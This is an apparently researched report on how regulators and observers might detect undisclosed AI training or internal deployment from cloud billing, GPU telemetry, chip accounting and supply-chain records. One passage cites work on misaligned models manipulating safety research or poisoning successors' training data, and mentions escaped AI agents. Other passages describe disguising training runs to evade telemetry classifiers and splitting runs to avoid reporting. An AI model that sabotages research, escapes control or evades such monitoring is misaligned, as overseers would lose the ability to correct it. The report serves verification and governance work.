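# Detecting undisclosed AI development from the activity of cloud providers, chip suppliers and other business partners

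## Hidden AI development and the companies that supply it

Undisclosed AI development is the training, testing or internal use of an AI system that the developer has not revealed to those who have a right or reason to know about it, such as regulators, other governments or the public. A developer can rarely carry out such a project alone, because it needs chips, rented computers, electricity, buildings and money from others. Each of these suppliers, or third parties, sees part of the work, and outsiders can see some of what the suppliers do. How much observers can infer about the hidden project from this visible activity matters to regulators and intelligence agencies, and to journalists and researchers without special access.

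For example, the American AI company Anthropic made an early version of its model Claude Mythos available for internal use on 24 February 2026 without announcing it. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that a draft blog post about the model was in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its test results.

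Any customer who already had early access to Mythos would have known about it in early March. Any company that supplied the computers had hosted an enormous job, whether or not it knew what the job was. An outside company also made the publishing software that stored the draft. According to Nolan, that software made uploaded files public unless the user chose otherwise, and Anthropic blamed human error. A trace is anything a third party does or records because of a project. The trace that revealed Mythos came through a supplier's default setting, and two security researchers and a reporter found it. If Anthropic had changed that setting, it might have kept Mythos secret for another twelve days.

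### What can be undisclosed

A known developer may run an unannounced training job in a publicly known data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates this problem from the search for hidden data centres, because the building is known and the difficulty is accounting for what its chips did. The Chinese developer DeepSeek offers a recent example. In February 2026, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, quoted a senior US official who said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. The official said the chips were probably in the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia, but did not say how the US government knew.

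Technical evidence that did not come from suppliers emerged months later. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, found numerical patterns matching Blackwell hardware in DeepSeek's released weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The method does not show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got them. It also needs published weights, so it cannot be used on a model that stays private.

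An unannounced training run may break an export rule or, one day, a treaty limit. It may also give its owner a lead before anyone can respond. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) therefore want warning signs that appear before a state gains a meaningful advantage.

A company may have finished training an undisclosed model and already be using it internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, which it defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may also use a model internally and never release it.

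The worry here is that a private model may have weaker safeguards than a public one and better access to the company's code, chips and training data. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe how a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could manipulate safety research or poison the data used to train its successors. There is some evidence that internal use is where trouble first appears. As IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting Mythos act more widely inside the company, and the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. (IST is the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.)

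Disclosure can also be partial. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53, a California law, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but does not specify what they must reveal about the models themselves. A regulator may therefore have some information about a model that the public knows nothing about.

A project may also run at a site that outsiders have not identified, and perhaps they don't know its owner either. Such a site receives no inspections or log audits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that this is the weak point of any treaty that relies on controlling chips, because if nobody can find hidden facilities, inspectors can monitor only the capacity that owners choose to show.

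### Why a developer might stay silent, and whether it could

Many of the reasons for hiding AI development are ordinary commercial ones. Charnock and colleagues observe that competitors benefit from learning about a new training run well before the model's release, and that admitting how little human oversight a model receives could attract regulators. Stix and colleagues expect the commercial motive to grow. Once a model can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, a company may gain more by using it than by selling access to it, since the buyers would include its rivals.

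*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds political motives for secrecy. A company going through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities grow extremely fast, might fear that its government would slow it down or nationalise it. Or the government might itself insist on secrecy for national security reasons.

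Companies also have strong reasons to make their work public. A famous product attracts staff, customers and investors, and people in the industry like to boast. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear answer on how companies would treat models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and 20 per cent expected public release. The sample is small and records expectations rather than conduct. One participant described a middle course, in which a company trains a large model and never releases it, but uses it to teach the cheaper models that it sells. This would be hard for outsiders to detect, because the company's revenue, customers and data centres would all look normal.

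The essay considers several objections to the idea that a company could keep such a secret. Hundreds of employees would know and some would talk, foreign spies would probably find out, investors want to see users, and large data centres show up in satellite images. The replies vary in quality. A small team directing thousands of AI workers would leave fewer people to leak, but this reply depends on the AI workers being as capable as the essay assumes. Sales of weaker models could help pay the bills. The reply about data centres seems the strongest, because it requires nothing new. The company would have put up most of the buildings beforehand, and a site that serves customers looks very similar to one that runs a powerful model for internal use. Even an honest whistleblower might struggle to be believed, since the public has heard so many inflated claims about AI. The essay concludes that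 a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning", which seems about right for a scenario with no precedent.

The evidence is mixed on whether a developer could hide an entire site. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that even classified government programmes probably obtained their chips through traceable channels at some point, and they doubt that any large data centre currently runs on buried transmission lines. However, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that naval reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, which makes covert power generation conceivable. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a very large undersea cluster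 is technically feasible but would be very hard to repair. A mine would be easier to service, and an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier still, because the equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments.

Chip records put a rough upper limit on how many chips all such schemes could use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. That limit is loose, because a million chips would fill ten clusters of 100,000.

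Judging by GPT-4 and Mythos, a developer can hide a model from the public for weeks or months. Hiding it from every supplier is much harder, but may be unnecessary if the suppliers say nothing or do not understand what they have seen.

### What a project needs, and how to measure it

| Input | Third parties that supply it | What they normally learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers, distributors | Who ordered how many, and the delivery address |
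| Rented computers | Cloud providers | The account holder, the number of chips and the hours of use |
| Electricity | Utilities, grid operators, generator makers | The size and steadiness of the load |
| Buildings | Landlords, builders, makers of cooling equipment | The capacity of the site and the construction schedule |
| Money | Banks, bondholders, other investors | The sum, the stated purpose and the terms |
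| Outside testing | Evaluation organisations, early-access customers | How the model behaves |

Only the testers in the last row necessarily work with the model itself, and they are also the people whom confidentiality agreements are most likely to silence. Most of the others see only quantities, and sometimes they can't tell who the true customer is. Wasil and colleagues list shell companies among the ways to evade financial monitoring.

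A few units connect these records. Compute means the computing work of training or running an AI system, or the capacity to do that work. Engineers measure the work in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. They often measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI. Megawatts (MW) measure how fast a site draws electricity.

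Suppose a site holds 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten put its draw at about 10 MW, or one kilowatt per chip. Scher and Thiergart's figure of roughly 130 MW for 100,000 H100s implies 13 MW instead. Both pairs of authors cite an Nvidia data sheet for the same server, so the difference is presumably rounding. An H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the number formats common in training. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, and Unemployment Labs assumes 35 per cent in its own estimates. At that rate the site performs

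10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second

and reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 33 days. Wasil and colleagues give 10<sup>25</sup> as the approximate training compute of the most powerful models of 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four treaty proposals that would prohibit training runs above a fixed size, with limits that range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The site would pass the lowest limit in a little over three days. It would need nine years to reach the highest.

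Working backwards from electricity to compute is less reliable. Scher and Thiergart report that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. After two years, the same 10 MW supports about 25,600 H100-equivalents, so a utility that knows a site's load but not the age of its chips could misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of two or three. A serious project can also be smaller than this. Unemployment Labs estimates that the recent Chinese models it examined each took roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. Each Blackwell does more work than an H100, but such a cluster would probably still draw less than 10 MW, and satellite imagery is not dependable below that size.

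### Two inferences

Suppose a cloud provider's records show that one customer kept 10,000 chips busy for 33 days. The provider can be fairly sure that the customer ran a large job, and by monitoring the workload it may be able to tell training from other uses. The provider is using private records to infer what its customer did.

An outsider has none of the cloud provider's records. The outsider sees that the provider has ordered more chips, borrowed money or broken ground on a new site, and has to guess why. This evidence is much weaker than the records, and it bears directly only on the provider. Even if the provider would know about hidden AI development, it does not follow that outsiders would know by watching the provider. The same problem arises in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI agents that have escaped human control, because cloud providers and other vendors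 can see many of the relevant traces but are not the people watching for AI risks.

Companies' visible actions also have innocent explanations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats heavy spending by large technology firms as an implicit forecast that transformative AI is coming, but notes that a firm might spend just as much because it fears falling behind a competitor. An outsider who sees only the spending cannot tell which motive explains it, let alone whether the firm has a secret project.

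So the evidence has to travel along a chain:

**project → supplier's knowledge → supplier's visible action → observer's belief**

Detecting a hidden AI project through its supplier can fail at any step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden project leaves revealing records with its supplier 90% of the time, that a supplier with such records does something visible because of them 30% of the time, and that an observer notices the action and interprets it correctly 50% of the time. The chance of detecting the project this way is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135, or about one in seven, even though the supplier has revealing records in 90% of cases.

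Suppliers sometimes meet a customer's request without knowing what the customer is doing. A utility, for example, may strengthen a power line just because a customer asked for 10 MW. The new line is then good evidence of a large load but no evidence of what the utility believes the power is for. A supplier's silence is even harder to interpret. When Reuters asked about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips, Nvidia declined to comment, which it might have done whether or not it knew where the chips had gone.

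## What a cloud provider can tell about a customer's work

A cloud provider probably learns more about a large AI project in progress than any other supplier does, because it owns the machines, meters their use and repairs them. It does not normally read its customers' code or data, but its billing and maintenance records show a good deal about the work.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed using these records to check on AI developers. They compared cloud providers to banks, which governments require to identify their customers, keep records and prevent illicit payments. A cloud provider could play a similar part for very large computing jobs. To find out what providers already collect, the researchers read the privacy policies of several large and small companies and interviewed six providers.

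| Kind of record | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster (a group of linked computers) | Power draw, traffic between computers | Yes |
| Single computer | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do |
| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | Normally not |

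These records vary in reliability. The customer supplies the identity details and can falsify many of them. A bank may commission an intelligence report on who really owns a risky client, and Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could afford similar checks because so few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. The provider generates the billing records itself, so they are very hard for a customer to alter. A customer may also disguise the work itself, so some technical readings may be misleading.

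The connections between chips matter as much as their number. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so groups of chips that cannot communicate quickly with each other are unlikely to be working on the same run. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that everyday use of a model needs much less communication between chips. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which helps show whether computers elsewhere are taking part in the run. Power draw is a cruder guide because, although a busy computer draws far more power than an idle one, its consumption does not rise in proportion to its workload.

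### Estimating training compute from chip-hours

A provider can estimate how much computing a customer did from the bill. The calculation is

compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of use × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job actually achieves. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. With the same peak speed and 35 per cent utilisation as in the earlier example, the total is

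20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 5.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 0.35 = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The bill does not show utilisation. The total would be 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 25 per cent utilisation, 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 50 per cent and about 10<sup>26</sup> at 100 per cent, but a customer who trains in a lower-precision number format can get roughly twice as many operations from the same chip. The provider can narrow the range with hardware measurements, such as counts of the instructions each chip has executed.

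In an example from Heim and colleagues, a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip, that setup would produce about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so roughly 38,000 chips would be enough. Estimates of this kind are good to within a factor of about two, as the gap illustrates.

The result is also only an upper limit on the size of any single job, since the customer might have used the chips for one big training run, for several small ones, or to serve a finished model to the public. It is also unclear whether a developer's total should include a run that failed halfway or the experiments that came before it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for deciding which activities to count.

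Still, even a rough estimate from a provider would be useful, because governments have few other sources. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training compute to decide which models face extra duties, and according to the forum post *FLOP Around and Find Out*, the compute figures come entirely from developers.

A more serious problem is that a capable model may fall below the threshold. The recent Chinese models that Unemployment Labs examined are an example. If a Blackwell does two and a half times the work of an H100, the largest of those training runs (3,000 chips for three months) would come to about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but only a fifth of California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The smallest would come to about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below both. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis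 and Fist, 2026) cites estimates that better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that pace, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 10<sup>25</sup> two years later. A provider that looks only for runs above a fixed size will therefore miss more and more capable models unless regulators keep lowering the threshold.

### Telling training from everyday use

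Running a finished model to answer questions or do other work is called inference. Inference can occupy as many chips as training, so to tell them apart the provider has to look at how the customer uses the chips. Heim and colleagues call this workload classification.

A cloud provider could probably recognise a large training run by several features. The run would use tens of thousands of chips at once and keep them at a fairly constant level of activity. The chips would exchange data in patterns that reflect how engineers divide a model among them, while little data would pass between the cluster and the internet. By contrast, a service that answers the public's questions has to exchange data with its users and is busier at some hours than others.

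Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider start with a short list of the clusters large enough to train a leading model efficiently. The provider then collects examples of known jobs on those clusters and uses them to set thresholds or train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into categories. When a customer requests one of the listed clusters, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks what the chips are for. It compares the answer with the classifier's result and investigates further if the two conflict or the result is uncertain.

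Earlier classifiers could distinguish AI jobs that used ten different model designs with about 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned against relying on that figure because the researchers who built the classifiers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs would be more varied. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

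### Hidden training and chip telemetry

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) set out to test a customer who was trying to avoid detection, which none of that earlier work had done. (ML is machine learning, and telemetry here means a chip's readings of its own state.) Every second, they took nine readings from Nvidia GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Collecting these readings does not measurably slow the job, and none of them exposes the customer's code, data or model weights. A more detailed monitoring tool that other researchers had tried added at least 1,200 per cent to the running time.

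A cloud provider should be able to distinguish training from inference because the two require different computation. During inference, data passes through the model once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text, and a developer can't train the model without the backward pass.

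Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the Blackwell B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that they had disguised, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They classified the readings with a random forest, in which many decision trees (here 400) vote on the answer.

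The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time overall. It detected 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work. When the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, using undisguised jobs, its accuracy never fell below 99 per cent.

The researchers tested disguised runs in five rounds, each time devising new ways to fool the classifier and then retraining it on the results. The table gives the range of detection rates across the disguises. The last column is the better guide to real use because it shows how a retrained classifier did against disguises the researchers had left out of its training.

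| Round | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining, disguise still unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5 | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. The fifth round was the hardest because the evader could study the classifier from the previous round. Rahman and Tajdari liken this to a developer stealing the regulator's software. As the first column shows, some new disguises got past the existing classifier nearly every time, so it is risky to install such a system and then leave it running without retraining it.

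It is harder to say how well these results would carry over to a very large run. The experiments used about 117 GPU-hours in total, with roughly five minutes per run and at most eight GPUs at a time. The hypothetical 10,000-chip run described earlier would use nearly eight million GPU-hours. Greater size may well help the provider, because runs on several GPUs were easier to detect than runs on one, and traffic between chips gives a classifier more data. But the same two researchers invented the disguises and built the classifier, and a company with a lot of money at stake might think of a disguise they didn't.

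The classifier judged work in stretches of 30 seconds, and its false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent means that it wrongly flagged about 31 in every thousand stretches of innocent work. A provider watching a job for weeks would have tens of thousands of stretches to combine, so occasional random errors would average out. But a customer whose legitimate work resembles training would keep looking suspicious for as long as the work continued. The provider can adjust the threshold for raising an alarm, and Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to choose a more sensitive setting than a provider that wants to keep its customers.

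All of this depends on accurate readings. A cloud provider controls its own machines and can collect the readings itself, but a developer that owns its data centre could tamper with them unless the chips had special protection.

### Runs divided among accounts or providers

A developer could also divide a training run into pieces, each too small to report. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. If the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a developer uses 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with each of three providers, none of them has to report it, although the whole run comes to 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

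Their solution has two stages. Each provider first checks a job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the connections between its computers. The provider classifies the job as training if it exceeds the thresholds for all three, and as potential training if it exceeds only one or two. If the customer says that the job is training, the provider accepts that. The threshold for total operations has to be far below the legal limit, or the pieces would escape notice. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations where the limit is 10<sup>26</sup>.

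The second stage groups all of one customer's flagged jobs across accounts and providers. It adds up the computation used by jobs that follow one another, and by jobs that run at the same time and exchange large amounts of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

The check on speed is useful because, Seferis and Fist assume, no developer wants to spend more than about 18 months training a model that competitors may overtake in the meantime. To reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time, a customer would need about 6,000 H100s running continuously at 35 per cent utilisation. A provider could therefore look into any customer using that many chips long before the customer's total reached the limit.

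This argument rests on stated assumptions, and nobody has yet tested it on real providers. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host a leading training run. That is plausible for runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but surely many more companies could supply the few thousand chips behind the Chinese models mentioned above. It also assumes that providers know who their customers are. If one developer rents through two companies with no visible connection, nobody will add the two rentals together. Providers would also have to share their reports with each other or with a central body, which they so far do only in part. Seferis and Fist consider this mainly a political problem, since the providers already hold most of the data.

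The method has one acknowledged technical weakness, which is that it would fail if the parts of a training run could proceed almost independently, exchanging very little data. Developers have managed something like this with small models, but nobody knows whether it would work for the largest ones.

Seferis and Fist are relaxed about false alarms. They reason that so few companies can afford leading training runs that a few unnecessary inspections would be a small burden. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Fist also co-wrote, expresses more concern about reporting innocent customers. That concern matters more at a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations than at 10<sup>26</sup>, because the lower threshold covers many more customers. A customer could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations with 1,000 H100s in about a month.

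### What providers must record and report

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the law require cloud providers to identify customers above a certain level of compute and report those that posed a high risk. It argued that cloud access is easier to control precisely than chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut the customer off at any time.

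The US government soon took up part of the idea. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also required owners of clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, to report the clusters' existence and location. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for cloud providers, which drew on both this order and one that President Trump had issued in 2021 (Fist, *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, 2024). Providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including the customers of foreign resellers.

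Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. The 2021 order offered a separate basis for the identity checks, but the checks do not seem to have become law. In June 2026, the think tank CNAS (2026) said that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify who their customers were or to share that information with the government. It thought that providers probably knew something about their largest customers anyway, but that this informal knowledge was a poor substitute for a reporting system.

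Since then the US debate has centred on China. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, argues that if the United States keeps trying to restrict China's access to the most advanced AI, it will eventually have to restrict cloud access too. US export rules limit the sale of advanced chips, but the Commerce Department has not traditionally treated renting out their computing power as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would give the department authority over remote access, including the power to require licences and impose penalties. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

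On 16 November 2026, without waiting for the Senate, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to bring the safeguards on remote access to advanced chips into line with those on physical exports. CNAS made its assessment before this rule, so providers may now have duties they lacked in June. A separate bill introduced that month, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers tell the department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Reporting would be voluntary, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

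These measures would do little to reveal an American company's secret training run on an American cloud. Even Biden's order relied on domestic developers to report their own training runs, which is why Heim and colleagues recommended extending the providers' record-keeping to domestic customers. EU rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic, but these reports cover whole sites and are meant for environmental policy.

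### The privacy objection

Many people would object to a system in which cloud companies watch their customers and report to the government. Businesses, hospitals and political organisations all rely on the cloud, and a system built to find dangerous AI projects could later serve other purposes. A government might monitor its critics, or pass what it learned to a favoured company. Even records that omit the contents of a job can be sensitive, since they could reveal a new training run to competitors. Heim and colleagues also concede that detailed readings from the chips might reveal information about a customer's data.

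Critics of the 2024 proposal objected especially to the requirement to identify all foreign customers, however little they rented. They argued that it would invade privacy and make American providers less competitive, while doing little to stop cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues answer that their scheme would cover only the few customers with enough chips to train a leading model. Regulators would receive broad usage figures, and the provider could keep the detailed records and release them only for an investigation or a court case. Rahman and Tajdari can also point out that their classifier determines only whether a GPU is training a model, without access to anything the customer has written.

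Under US constitutional law, courts have similarly given people generally less protection for records that a business holds about them than for the contents of their private communications, so usage-meter readings would probably receive less protection than encrypted data. But a provider that monitors customers only because the government told it to might count as an agent of the government, and the constitutional limits on searches would then apply to it.

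The replies are convincing for a scheme that covers a handful of companies renting tens of thousands of chips, but they become weaker as the threshold falls. As discussed above, it would have to fall because capable models need less compute each year and because providers can detect a divided run only if they look at the smaller pieces. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the scheme would cover start-ups and perhaps some university groups.

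### What the provider cannot see

Even a provider with perfect records of how its chips were used would not know what the resulting model could do. Two developers can use the same number of operations and end up with very different models because one had better data or methods. The provider also doesn't see the results of the developer's tests.

The purpose of a model is similarly hidden. Biden's order set special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because someone might use them to design a pathogen. A provider could not have checked whether a customer fell under that rule without looking at the data. Some newer chips may offer a way around this, because they contain a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, in which a customer can prove a particular fact about a job without revealing anything else. Developers could in principle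 use it to show that they had run a certain safety test or left out a certain dataset, but Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully validated these techniques in practice.

A provider that correctly identifies a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP still can't tell from its records whether the developer has reported it to the government. Heim and colleagues suggest making the customer prove that it has notified the government before the provider grants access to enough chips for a reportable run. Without such a rule the provider would have to ask, and it may prefer not to if it has invested in the customer.

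## What chip sales, electricity use and buildings show

When a developer runs its own chips in its own building, no cloud provider keeps records of the work, but somebody still had to make and sell the chips, supply the electricity and put up the building. Outsiders can therefore look for such a project by counting the world's AI chips and working out how many are unaccounted for, or by searching for sites where hidden chips might be running.

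### Counting chips by subtraction

The limit of about a million untraced chips mentioned earlier comes from chip accounting, which subtracts the chips with known owners from the total made. The remainder is a rough limit on the largest cluster that an unknown owner could have. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's figures:

20.2 million made − 15.7 million traced to an owner = 4.5 million untraced

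These figures are given in chips but appear to be H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million in that unit. Of the 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers as a group and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The subtraction alone supports only the 4.5 million figure, and lowering it to a million relies on a judgement about how much further research could trace.

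Even a limit of a million leaves room for a hidden cluster three times the size of the largest known AI data centre in June 2025, which had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Building such a cluster unnoticed would be very difficult, but chip accounting can't rule it out.

The method also subtracts one large estimate from another, so a small error in either can change the result a lot. Nvidia does not publish the number of chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates it from the company's revenue and reported prices. If revenue from one chip model is $30 billion and the chips sell for $30,000 each, Nvidia sold a million of them. An estimate that used a price of $27,000, which is 10 per cent too low, would give 1.11 million, or about 110,000 too many.

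In March 2026, after Amazon disclosed its own volumes, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million. In April, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or about 5 per cent. That is as much computing power as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced.

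The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the 20.2 million the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. If the world's stock has grown at the same 2.5-fold rate, it will reach about 50 million at the end of 2026. Five per cent of the stock would then be 2.5 million, up from 1 million a year earlier. Researchers would have to trace a growing share of all chips to keep the limit at 1 million.

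An observer who compared the number of chips sold with the number running would find a gap even if there were no hidden projects, because chips take time to ship and install. Epoch estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, if chips take roughly a quarter of a year to go from sale to operation. On that assumption, about 4 million more had been sold but were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation.

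### Owners, locations and uses

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has identified sites holding only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. At least 12.7 million more have a known owner but no identified site. Epoch looked only for large and visible data centres, so a more thorough search would locate more chips.

The limit of a million therefore applies only to owners whom outsiders don't know about, not to a known company that runs a secret project on chips it openly owns. Google, for example, holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A secret training run on 100,000 of them would use 2 per cent of Google's stock.

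The owner of an AI chip is often not its user. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they rent out much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so a list of owners gives almost no indication of how many chips these two developers can use.

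Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These estimates would help an observer notice a developer with far more compute than its public products need. They would be little help in detecting a secret run that used a few per cent of the developer's compute, because their uncertainty is larger than that.

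Customs records give a rough idea of where chips are. Epoch's analysis of them suggests that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Records like these may show that a country has more chips than it admits to, but they do not show which building the chips are in.

### The companies that make the chips

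Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so observers have a way to check how many are made. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

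Every finished chip needs a processor, several stacks of memory and a slot on a packaging line, so the records of different suppliers should agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chip uses eight memory stacks and that the three memory makers have sold 80 million stacks for this purpose. Those stacks are enough for at most 10 million finished chips. If the packaging companies report 9 million, defects and unsold stock could explain the difference, but a report of 12 million would mean that at least one company's figures are wrong. Epoch has started to assemble public estimates of this kind, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how much processor, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use.

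Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert factory could not produce frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex. Nearly every chip in a hidden project must therefore have come from a known factory.

The factory sells chips to their designer, which often sells them to a company that assembles servers. TSMC can therefore know exactly how many chips it made for Nvidia without knowing who is running any of them. Records of who has the chips become less reliable with every sale, particularly when the chips pass through resellers.

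Nvidia sometimes checks on its customers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, uses Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. This calculation is fairly precise for one company, though much less so for the whole world. It doesn't show where the missing chips went, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled.

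In another case, a broker's $120 million order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled, so the visit does not appear to have prevented the alleged smuggling.

### Smuggled chips

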